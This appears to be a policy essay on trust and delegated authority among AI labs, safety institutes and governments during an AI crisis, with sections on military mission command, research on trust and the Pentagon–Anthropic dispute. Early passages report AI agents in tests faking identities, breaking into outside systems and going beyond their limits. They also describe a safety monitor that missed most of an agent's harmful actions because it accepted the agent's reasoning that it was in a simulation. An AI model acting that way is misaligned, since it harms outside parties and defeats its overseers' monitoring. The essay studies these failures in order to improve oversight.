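These groups gained whatever experience they have on models that newer ones are rapidly replacing. METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would take) that a model completes in half of its attempts. In November 2026 it reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow roughly tenfold in a year, or about 3.3 doublings. An evaluator who stopped testing models at the end of 2025 and returned a year later would face systems that could handle tasks ten times as long. The time horizon would also double while the Super Intelligence Force was preparing its report.

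Experience does not necessarily lose its value at the same speed. A time horizon measures what a model can do, but the duty manager needs to know what an agent is likely to do and what the warning signs are. Some of these behaviours and signs change slowly. Anthropic had described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier models, and concluded that the 2026 incidents were more severe examples of known faults. An engineer who had learned from an older model that agents given impossible tasks look for ways around the rules would have had a useful warning about the newer ones.

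Knowledge of how one particular model behaves probably goes out of date much faster. Anthropic built a simulated exercise like the one in which Mythos 5 had uploaded its package, and counted how often each of eight models did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. Opus 4.7 did so in 22 percent of runs, Opus 4.8 in 39 percent and Mythos 5 in 82 percent. The rate was 12 percent for Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. The lab cautions that its automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. But they vary so widely that someone who had worked mainly with Opus 4.7 would have badly underestimated the risk from Mythos 5, and someone who then learned to expect the worst would have overestimated the risk from Sonnet 5.

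General emergency skills should last longest, because isolating a machine or phoning a victim does not depend on which model is involved. Labs and institutes could therefore let staff keep their authority over such steps when the model changes, but require fresh practice before anyone relies on a hunch about how a new model will react to being stopped. Anthropic's simulated exercises are one way to get that practice. They give quick feedback, and the lab can repeat them for every model.

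### Whether AI advisers can fill the gap

An AI system could supply some of the missing competence. It can read logs faster than any engineer and is available at any hour, and by 2026 the best systems were very good at forecasting. AFP reported in October that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with 20 points in spring 2025.

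These results are relevant to the part of a crisis where people have the least evidence to guide them. The duty manager has no record of predicting how foreign governments react to a loss of service. A forecasting system would at least have a long record of scored predictions, so the lab could check how often its 70 percent forecasts had come true. Estimates of that quality would help in deciding whether to stop every agent.

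Forecasting contests leave out much of the work of judging a crisis, though. Their questions have precise wording and a date by which the answer will be known. In a crisis, someone has to think of the right question first, and much of the relevant information may be confidential or wrong. An adviser that estimates a 5 percent chance of serious harm to patients has not settled whether containing the agent justifies that risk. That depends on what the public is willing to risk, and somebody with the authority to answer for the choice has to make it.

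Another problem arises if the adviser runs on the model under suspicion or a closely related one. Lab staff would naturally use their own company's models, as Anthropic's staff did. Their first search of the records used an AI agent and missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident. A later, much wider search, also using Claude, found all four incidents.

A more worrying result came from Anthropic's test of whether its monitoring would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor, based on an earlier Claude model, flagged only about 1 percent of the agent's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. When the researchers removed the reasoning, leaving only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. An adviser could mislead the duty manager in the same way, by passing on the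 suspect agent's account in a confident summary.

In the same experiment, separate copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the results of individual actions without the history were much more likely than the original to recognise a real system. Even a closely related adviser may therefore do better if it sees the raw record instead of the agent's explanation. But this evidence comes from incidents in which Anthropic found no attempt at concealment or coordination. A hostile system might disguise its actions as well as its reasons, or leave misleading entries in the logs.

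A lab that wants AI advice in a crisis should probably get it from another developer's model, running on separate machines, and test it beforehand on past incidents such as these four. The lab would have to decide in advance whether it could show confidential logs to a competitor's system. The separation is also practical, because an adviser running on the same model as the agents would go offline with them if the duty manager decided to stop them all.

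## What mutual trust means

A duty manager with good judgment may still wait for permission to act, either because the lab's executives don't allow acting without it or because the manager expects them to punish an honest mistake. The U.S. Army calls mutual trust essential to mission command for this reason. It defines mutual trust as the shared confidence of commanders, subordinates and partners that they can rely on each other and that each is competent at the assigned tasks. This confidence grows out of shared experience, and a leader's own example encourages it most.

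### Three directions of trust

The Army wants trust to run throughout the chain of command and between neighbouring units. That covers three different relationships:

- Superiors trust a subordinate's judgement enough to delegate authority.
- Subordinates trust their superiors to stand by them. They use their initiative more readily if they believe that the commander trusts them and will "accept and support the outcome of their decisions".
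- Colleagues trust one another. When one commander departs from the plan, neighbouring commanders who trust that person can adjust their own actions without waiting for detailed instructions from above.

Any one of these can fail while the other two hold. In the 2 a.m. case, the outside company gets its warning at 2.30 if the duty manager, the evaluator and the official all act on their own judgement. But if the lab's executives do not trust the manager's judgement, and so require a call to one of them before anyone rings the institute, the manager needs an hour to reach an executive. The other two still take ten minutes each, so the warning arrives at 3.20.

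The warning is just as late if the manager has written authority from the executives but doubts that they would defend a mistaken decision. Perhaps a colleague missed a promotion after stopping an agent that turned out to be harmless. The manager calls an executive anyway, to share the blame. The executives may never notice the problem, because the call looks to them like ordinary caution.

People inside a lab can also trust each other when outsiders do not trust the lab. The manager rings the institute at 2.10, but the evaluator suspects that labs play down their incidents and spends an hour checking the logs before ringing the official, so the warning again arrives at 3.20. The executives could not have prevented this by delegating more, because nobody at the lab has authority over the evaluator.

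In practice these failures probably tend to occur together. In *Intra-organisational trust*, a research review for a British professional body, Barends, Wietrak and Rousseau (2024) distinguish vertical trust (between leaders and subordinates) from horizontal trust (between colleagues). They advise employers to measure the two separately, because one can be high while the other is low. But one survey they cite, of 143 employees in Poland, found a correlation of 0.74 between the two, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

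Superiors may also trust their subordinates without the subordinates knowing it. *Felt trust* (De Jong, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of many earlier studies, found a correlation of only 0.33 between how far people felt trusted and how far the other person trusted them. Feeling trusted was more closely related to people's own trust in the other person (0.46), so subordinates may partly be assuming that the other person feels as they do. People who felt trusted were also more likely to try to change how things were done (0.36). The researchers are highly critical of the studies they pooled and call their own results tentative. Still, executives who trust their duty manager would be unwise to assume that the manager knows it.

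### What trust adds to reliance

*Measuring team trust* (Feitosa, Grossman and colleagues, 2020) quotes one of the best-known definitions of trust, which the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman proposed in 1995. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what others do, based on the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. The last part fits delegation well, because an executive who is asleep at 2 a.m. can't monitor or control the people acting on their behalf.

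Mayer, Davis and Schoorman named three grounds for trusting someone. Ability is having the relevant skills, benevolence is wishing the other person well, and integrity is keeping to principles such as honesty and fairness. An executive might doubt whether the duty manager can read the logs, cares what happens to the lab, or would admit to causing the problem. Training would remove only the first of these doubts. The Army similarly lists competence, character and commitment as the personal qualities behind trust.

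Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, and trustworthiness is a quality of the person they trust, so one can exist without the other. Executives may trust an incompetent manager who is charming, or distrust a competent one who is awkward. Delegation needs trust that matches trustworthiness, so a lab that raised trust among its staff without regard to whether it was deserved could make its response to a crisis worse.

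The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Immanuel Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his walks. If he had overslept, they might have been disappointed but not betrayed, because they relied on his habits and not on his goodwill towards them. A lab relies on an automatic cut-out in the same way, and would not be betrayed if it broke. For Baier, trusting people means letting them look after something you care about, with some discretion over how they do it. A commander does something similar when issuing a mission order.

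The political scientist Russell Hardin gave an account based more on self-interest in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002). In his view, I trust you when I think you have your own reasons to take my interests seriously, usually because you want our relationship to continue. Your interests then include mine, rather than just happening to coincide with them. For example, I count on oncoming drivers to keep to their side of the road because nobody wants a crash, but they have no particular concern for me.

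### Whether self-interest is enough

Predictable self-interest is enough for some kinds of delegation. An official can count on a lab to stop an agent that is destroying the lab's own data, even without thinking well of the lab. But this works only for actions that people can list in advance. Delegated initiative is meant for situations nobody foresaw, so a superior cannot predict where a subordinate's interests will lie.

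Hardin's kind of trust is more useful when something unexpected happens. A manager who hopes to stay at the lab for years has a reason to ask what the executives would want, even when no rule covers the case. But the manager may lose this reason if admitting a mistake would end their career, because there is no future relationship left to protect, or if they expect that nobody will ever find out. The executives then depend on the manager's integrity or concern for the people at risk.

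After a false alarm, executives have a long-term interest in backing a manager who made an honest mistake, even if blaming the manager would be a convenient way to limit the immediate embarrassment. The rest of the staff will be watching, and they will stop acting alone if the lab punishes the first person who tries.

Barends and colleagues summarise two meta-analyses that broadly fit this argument. One pooled experiments on games in which players can cooperate or exploit each other. Trust predicted cooperation better the more the players' interests conflicted. The other covered 150 studies of relationships between organisations. Partners who trusted each other's integrity had much lower running costs for monitoring and haggling, while trust in a partner's competence made almost no difference to those costs.

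Self-interest may be enough for a lab and an institute to carry out steps they have agreed on and can check afterwards, such as passing on a warning within an hour. But where one side could hide something, the other needs some confidence in its honesty.

### How closely trust goes with performance

The main evidence that trust helps teams comes from *Trust and team performance* (de Jong, Dirks and Gillespie, 2016), which pooled 112 studies covering 7,763 teams. It found a correlation of 0.30 between team members' trust in one another and team performance. Squaring the correlation shows that trust is associated with about 9 percent of the variation in performance. Even so, the correlation is slightly higher than the average of 0.26 that ScienceForWork's *Trust*, a summary for managers, reports for other meta-analyses of teams.

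The correlation between trust and performance may exist because success makes people trust each other. It held when de Jong and colleagues accounted for the team's past performance and its trust in its leader, which weakens this explanation but does not rule it out. ScienceForWork warns that studies of this type cannot show that trust causes better performance.

The way researchers measure trust may also exaggerate its importance. Feitosa and colleagues pooled 118 studies and found a weaker relationship between trust and performance in those that measured performance later than trust, or that got the two measurements from different sources. They counted 46 measures of trust and pointed out that some include questions about performance, which would inflate the correlation. Morrissette and Kisamore's *Trust and performance in business teams* (2020), which covers 55 studies and 3,671 teams,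 gives a higher figure of 0.48, but part of the difference may come from the method, because its studies took all their measurements at one time.

De Jong and colleagues found that the relationship was stronger in teams whose members relied on each other's work and had different skills, so that they could not easily replace one another. The manager, evaluator and official could not easily replace one another either. The relationship was strongest in teams where leaders make the decisions and others carry them out. This offers less support for mission command, which spreads decisions more widely.

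All of this research concerns trust among the members of a team, so it provides little evidence about whether executives should trust a duty manager to act alone or whether the manager can count on the executives' support.

### Distrust inside the US Army

In a 2019 U.S. Army news article, General Stephen Townsend, then head of the Army's training command, admitted that "many in our Army" found mission command "confusing or insincere". A clearer manual can deal with confusion, but insincerity is a more serious problem for trust between superiors and subordinates, because it implies that commanders promised freedom and then withheld it. General Mark Milley, the chief of staff, conceded that the Army preached mission command without necessarily practising it from day to day. In Army Times' *how changes to mission command will mean soldiers taking risks* (2019), Townsend complained of too much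 direction from the top and a "philosophy of compliance", especially at home bases and in small-unit training.

Townsend had also worried that years of war in Iraq and Afghanistan had worn away young leaders' confidence in making decisions. Suthoff (2019), in *What's Really Wrong with Mission Command*, replied that this was only a symptom of the Army's struggle to "underwrite" acceptable risk, that is, to have superiors take responsibility for the reasonable risks their subordinates run.

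Subordinates who lack that assurance may hide even their own confusion. In *Empowering a Mission Command Climate*, Payne retells a sergeant major's story about a brigade commander in Afghanistan who ended a briefing by asking whether everyone understood the mission. Everyone said yes, then began asking for clarification as soon as he left the room. Payne thinks the commander had not built a relationship in which people could admit confusion without fear of reprisal.

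Wong and Gerras (2015), in *Lying to Ourselves*, found a similar reluctance to admit problems in the Army's official reports. The two, both retired officers at the Army War College, talked with scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders. The trouble began with demands that nobody could meet. A 2002 study had found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of compulsory training into 256 available days. In 2012 Army inspectors looked at companies preparing for deployment at 16 locations and found no location where the companies had completed every required task.

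Units could seldom admit that they had fallen short, so they reported full compliance. Officers typically denied at first that they had ever filed a false report, but began to hint otherwise after about 20 minutes of discussion. One captain described nine-man squads in which the smartest soldier took an online course nine times so that everyone would have a certificate. Staff officers at the Pentagon, who received such reports, admitted that they did not trust their own compliance figures. Wong and Gerras call this arrangement "mutually agreed deception".

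The habit extended to war zones. Some companies that came under fire shot back without knowing exactly where the attackers were, and kept quiet about it. A colonel explained that American units tended to rate local partner forces as unready at the start of a deployment and greatly improved by the end.

These accounts suggest that when subordinates distrust their superiors, the superiors can come to distrust them in turn. Officers who did not expect their superiors to accept an honest report of a shortfall covered it up. Superiors then had less reason to believe any report, and a commander who cannot believe reports has good reason not to delegate decisions. The same could happen at a lab. If executives reprimand teams that fail emergency drills, they may soon hear that every drill has succeeded, and will no longer know which duty managers are ready to act alone.

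Wong and Gerras did not survey a representative sample, so their work doesn't show how common false reporting was. Most of their examples involve paperwork that the officers considered pointless, and someone who fakes a training certificate may still report an enemy attack truthfully. But Wong and Gerras think that officers who repeatedly sign false statements become numb to it and stop seeing it as an ethical choice.

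### Trust between strangers

In an AI crisis, some people would have to rely on others they had never spoken to. The U.S. Army has a similar problem in large-scale combat, where units may be reassigned to new commanders often and at short notice. It tells commanders to assume a basic level of trust in new teams. Commanders should expect newcomers to work to a common standard until events prove otherwise, since everyone has learned the same approach to operations.

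In 1996, Debra Meyerson, Karl Weick and Roderick Kramer described something similar, which they called "swift trust". They focused on temporary groups such as film crews, whose members must depend on each other before they have time to get acquainted. They proposed that people in such groups trust each other's roles more than each other's personalities. A camera operator expects a sound recordist to do what sound recordists do, unless the recordist's work gives cause for doubt. Reputation helps too, since people who behave badly may not get the next job. The three proposed a theory of how such trust could arise but did not test how well it works.

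When the US Coast Guard responded to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, people from scattered units worked together at short notice. According to GAO's *Coast Guard* (2006), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, the service saved more than 33,500 of the estimated 60,000 people stranded by the storm. At the peak it had about 5,600 people in the region, including about 2,500 from other parts of the country. One helicopter crew consisted of a pilot from Florida, a copilot from Alabama and a rescue swimmer from Alaska. They did not need to know each other beforehand, because the Coast Guard trains its aviators to a single standard so that a crew chosen at random can fly any of its aircraft together. Inspection teams visit each air station to check that standards are the same everywhere.

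The copilot could therefore trust a stranger's ability by trusting the system that had trained and tested both of them. The crew also had an obvious common aim, getting people off rooftops, and none of them stood to gain by misleading the others.

Other arrangements helped the Coast Guard act quickly. Its legal authority to carry out rescues is permanent, so crews did not have to wait for the president to declare an emergency. Units practised their hurricane plans every year and had prepared some that would work without communications. The Coast Guard also expects its people to act within their authority without waiting for direction. When a junior pilot arrived over New Orleans to survey environmental damage and realised that the rescue helicopters could not talk to hospitals or landing sites, she abandoned the survey and used her aircraft to relay messages. GAO cautions that it is hard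 to say precisely why the response went so well, so nobody can separate the effect of common training from the effects of other factors.

Relations between agencies were much worse. PBS (2006) reported an earlier GAO finding that the wider response had suffered from multiple chains of command and confusion over whom to tell about requests for help. Those agencies had no common training, but their lack of clear leadership may have mattered more. Different organisations can prepare to work together, as the Coast Guard did in New Orleans by regularly holding exercises with state and local agencies. It had worked especially closely with the boat crews of Louisiana's wildlife department.

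Labs, institutes and government offices have no equivalent of the Coast Guard's common training. An evaluator who hears from an unfamiliar duty manager learns little from the job title, because each lab decides what its duty managers must know. Swift trust would therefore have little basis. The evaluator would also have to consider whether the lab had a reason to slant its account, a question the copilot from Alabama never had to ask about the pilot from Florida. A common standard for a few specific tasks, such as how to report an incident and what evidence to send with it, could give strangers grounds to trust each other's competence at those tasks, but it would do much less to assure them of each other's honesty.

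## Whether labs, safety institutes and governments trust one another

In 2026 the US government labelled one of the leading labs a risk to national security, defended the label in court, and kept working with the lab on cybersecurity. In September the president signed a safety pact with the lab's chief executive. Labs and governments can evidently cooperate without trusting each other much. Delegated initiative requires more trust, because each has to let the others decide things it cares about, sometimes without hearing about it until the next morning.

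### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The Pentagon once trusted Anthropic a good deal. Judge Rita Lin set out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic passed an 18-month vetting process for Top Secret work, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The agreement barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the military used the models, so it had to trust the Pentagon to honor the contract.

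In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept a new term allowing "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with surveillance data. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply the models without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the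 company.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Two episodes had alarmed him. By his account, Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that the Pentagon call them in real time whenever it needed an exception to one of the two limits. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the later appeal ruling at length, says press reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

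The first complaint is reasonable even to someone who thinks well of Anthropic. A commander who must phone a supplier during a battle faces referral delay, and the person who answers is outside the chain of command. The second is weaker. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude, and Lin found no sign that the company had ever tried to interfere with an operation. Treating a question as evidence of hostility also sets a bad example for an AI crisis, when labs and officials would have to ask each other awkward questions quickly.

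Neither side had much doubt about the other's ability. Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". The government doubted whether Anthropic would put the military's aims ahead of its own, which is a doubt about benevolence. Integrity was harder to agree on. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman define it as keeping to principles that the person deciding whether to trust finds acceptable. Anthropic kept to its principles despite serious consequences, and the Pentagon trusted it less for doing so.

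The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, suggested at a hearing in May that trust was the main issue and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", meaning limits Anthropic had not yet thought of, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Even a contract that settles the two known limits cannot show how a company will behave in a situation neither side foresaw.

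### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts. Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and had largely abandoned the claim that Anthropic could reach into models already in military use. Lin concluded that the government's only remaining argument specific to Anthropic was distrust, which arose mainly from the company's public criticism. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for speaking. She also found it hard to reconcile Michael's memo with an email he sent two days later, telling Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

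On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read a 2018 procurement law as covering the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. Anthropic had pointed out that it had no remote kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever. The judges also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

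The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, but it disagreed with Lin about the government's motive. Lin thought the government had acted because of Anthropic's public statements, while the majority thought it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

The majority was willing to assume that Anthropic had "noble intentions" and held that they made no difference. On that reasoning, the risk comes from a company's influence over its models, which every lab has, so a lab cannot remove the risk by being more honest or better disposed towards the government. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deliberate and deceptive subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade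 association, likewise warned of more uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position after Lin's decision. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of critical AI makes operations uncertain if it keeps control over lawful military uses. This is a good argument about weapons, because an army does not want its suppliers to have a say in how it fights.

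It is a poor guide to an AI crisis, in which the lab's staff may be the only people able to stop the system. Suppose that in the 2 a.m. case, one of the customers whose agents the duty manager could stop is a federal agency. Stopping every agent would cut the agency off from a service it relies on, which is close to what Michael feared. The appeal was about procurement, not emergency shutdowns, but a manager who had followed it might still want to call a lawyer before stopping the agents.

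Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. For now, only the designation under the 2018 law stands, because Lin set aside the other one.

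### Cooperation despite the dispute

The two sides still worked together despite the lawsuits. In April, Anthropic briefed senior officials from several agencies before giving outsiders access to its Mythos model. It later extended access to government partners. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI told the government before the public about weaknesses they had found in widely used cryptography.

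Self-interest explains much of this. The agencies wanted help defending their networks, and Anthropic wanted to remain useful to a government that could badly harm it. Hardin might still call it trust, but the government can end the relationship with a social media post, so a lab has little assurance about how officials will treat it after a crisis goes badly.

Other labs also had reasons to stay on good terms with the White House. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, August 2026) reported that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, and that the companies were proposing ideas that would keep their federal contracts. Lawmakers called the administration's strategy "ad-hoc". Confidentiality can make a company more willing to admit a weakness, but people outside the talks, such as an evaluator abroad or a duty officer at another agency,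 cannot rely on what the participants agree.

The public agreement came on 29 September, four days after the appeal ruling, when Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) also mentions protections against AI systems getting unintended access to other systems. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of appointing about ten people to oversee it.

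Some companies were already doing some of these things, or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, objected to relying so heavily on self-policing after the summer's hacking incidents. Jia wanted assurance that the labs' intentions matched the public's interest, which an audit of internal controls would not provide. ABC News reported that by November the administration still had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

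The auditor is the most useful part of the accord because an official who had read a candid audit of a lab's incident procedures would have some reason to believe the lab's duty manager at 3 a.m., even if the two had never spoken. This works only if the auditor is free to report failures and the official is allowed to read the report.

Michael, who is now working out how labs should report incidents, can design a good procedure without liking Anthropic, but the company has good reason to want precise rules about what it must report and what officials may do with the information. For now, the relationship between the US government and the labs can support such promises, but it would not support an understanding that each side should do whatever it thinks best and explain later, least of all with Anthropic.

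### Labs and the safety institutes

Relations between labs and institutes have been friendlier, partly because the institutes have had little power over the labs. ABC News reported that OpenAI urged policymakers to give the American institute, CAISI, more money and support. OpenAI would be unlikely to ask for that if it considered the institute incompetent or hostile, although a lab may also prefer a friendly tester to a regulator.

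CAISSI reports informally to the White House, so if the duty manager at Anthropic calls a CAISSI evaluator, the news may soon reach an administration whose president has called the company's staff "Leftwing nut jobs". The manager might trust the evaluator completely and still hesitate to call, because the evaluator cannot control where the information goes.

Britain's AI Security Institute has less of this problem. It has shown some candour by reporting that one of its own tests of Mythos 5 went wrong, which gives a lab grounds to believe that it will describe the lab's mistakes fairly. Of all the relationships between separate organisations, the institute's relationship with labs probably comes closest to supporting delegated initiative on technical questions. A lab could reasonably let a British evaluator who knows the model decide how serious a behaviour looks and whom in government to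 warn, but it would have less reason to let the evaluator decide whether to cut off the lab's customers.

### Rival labs

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include rival labs Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. That summer Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. Anthropic found two of OpenAI's models more willing than Claude to help with misuse, and OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer a large share of the questions in a test of factual accuracy.

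Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking the terms of service. WIRED reported in August 2025 that Anthropic would still allow access for safety testing. The two companies could thus keep cooperating on safety testing while suspecting each other of cheating elsewhere.

The Pentagon dispute brought harsher accusations. On 27 February, as OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, Amodei wrote a memo to Anthropic's staff that later reached the press. As quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater" and described much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon said about them as lies. Two weeks later, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting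 Anthropic in the appeals court. The brief is only slight evidence that staff at rival labs trust each other more than their executives do, because the employees filed it in a personal capacity and it concerned the government's conduct.

In July 2026, Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests without waiting for anyone to confirm OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion. This is some evidence that a lab would accept another's warning at face value.

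That disclosure was easy to act on because OpenAI was admitting its own failure, and companies seldom invent embarrassing stories about themselves. Anthropic could also respond by checking its own systems, with no more disruption than some delayed tests. A 2 a.m. call from OpenAI saying that Anthropic's agents were attacking someone would be harder to act on. OpenAI would be accusing a competitor and could gain customers if Anthropic shut down its service, and Amodei has accused OpenAI of lying. Anthropic's duty manager would want to see logs or network addresses before doing anything drastic.

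Rival labs can therefore promise each other to send specified evidence with any warning, and to review the evidence they receive within a set time. The recipient might stop a single agent in response to such a warning, because stopping it by mistake would do little harm. The record contains no evidence that one lab would stop its whole service on another's judgement.

### The dropped pause commitment

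Anthropic's critics have questioned its integrity for nearly the opposite reason to the Pentagon's. They think it gave up a principle when keeping it became a disadvantage. The safety policy it first published in 2023 committed it to pause developing more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026, the month of its clash with Hegseth, it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do research on the most advanced models.

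On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably did not all have the same complaint.

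Anthropic's argument has some merit. One company's pause might achieve little if its rivals carried on, and Amodei has publicly called for the whole industry to slow down. The company also changed its policy openly instead of quietly breaking it. But it knew about its competitors when it made the promise, and the promise was valuable because it did not depend on what they did. People who relied on it have learned that Anthropic may revise a safety commitment when circumstances make it hard to keep. Officials and evaluators would be sensible to apply that lesson to the lab's other voluntary promises, and to those of labs that never promised as much.

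The effect on a crisis is indirect. Pausing the development of a future model for months is different from stopping a running one for an hour, and Anthropic's staff did halt their tests promptly in July. The loss of trust would matter more afterwards, when the lab wanted people to believe its announcement that it had contained the incident. It could also affect the duty manager, who has to guess how the executives weigh safety against lost business, and who may doubt that they would put safety first because the company has explained why it won't stop alone.

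### Backing for people who stop a system

A lab has a single chain of command, so its executives can promise support and keep the promise themselves. Recent evidence about their attitude is fairly encouraging. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the company's caution on television and said it sometimes chooses not to train a model, as Rugaber and colleagues reported. When Anthropic's staff stopped the cybersecurity tests and discarded three days of training, the company published both decisions as things it had done right.

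The companies embraced these decisions, at least two of which rested on good evidence. The duty manager has less support. If the manager stops every agent on a suspicion that proves false, the executives will have angry customers and no benefit to justify the shutdown. It is unclear from Altman's remarks how he would treat the employee responsible.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to punish certain safety staff for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It does not give anyone authority to shut a system down. An ambiguous alert about one agent on one outside company's computers might not give staff reasonable cause to believe there is such a danger.

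Many oil and construction companies give workers "stop-work authority", a written right to halt a job they think is unsafe, and promise not to punish them for using it in good faith. The promise covers honest mistakes because workers who could be punished for being wrong would usually wait until they were sure. A lab could adopt the same rule for stopping a single agent, where a false alarm would do little harm. Stopping the whole service on weak evidence would be harder to forgive, so a manager could not safely assume support without an explicit promise.

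Past conduct may make some staff sceptical of such promises. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman apologised, and the company released former employees from the terms. OpenAI has had more than two years since to rebuild confidence, but people who worked there at the time will remember the agreements.

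Government staff may have more to fear. The two former officials who described CAISI's new reporting line to the Associated Press withheld their names to protect current staff from repercussions. Their caution does not prove that anyone would have suffered, but people who think a colleague could be punished for what a former official tells a reporter are unlikely to expect protection if they raise a false alarm about a powerful company. An evaluator who was formally authorised to warn other agencies, but had seen the centre's director fired within days, might still ask permission first.

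### Governments and foreign labs

The most capable Western labs are American, so most governments would depend on a foreign company in an AI crisis. Governments have had some discouraging experiences with these companies. For example, the Australian government learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare portal in June.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after the intrusions during their tests. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both labs how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers think the EU's AI Act exempts such tests as research. Where the Act applies, the Commission has been able since August to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide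 turnover.

An investigation need not mean the Commission thinks the labs are dishonest. Both labs had disclosed the incidents themselves, and investigators may confirm their accounts, which would give European officials better grounds for trust than a press release does. In the short run, though, the threat of a large fine encourages a lab to send its first message through lawyers. By warning a European company at 2.05, the duty manager would create evidence for a case against the lab.

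The Commission could reduce that problem by stating in advance that it will count a prompt warning in a lab's favour when it sets a penalty. This promise is narrow enough that a lab could check whether the Commission kept it. Legal duties can also partly substitute for trust, since a lab that is required to report a serious incident must do so whether or not it trusts the official who receives the report.

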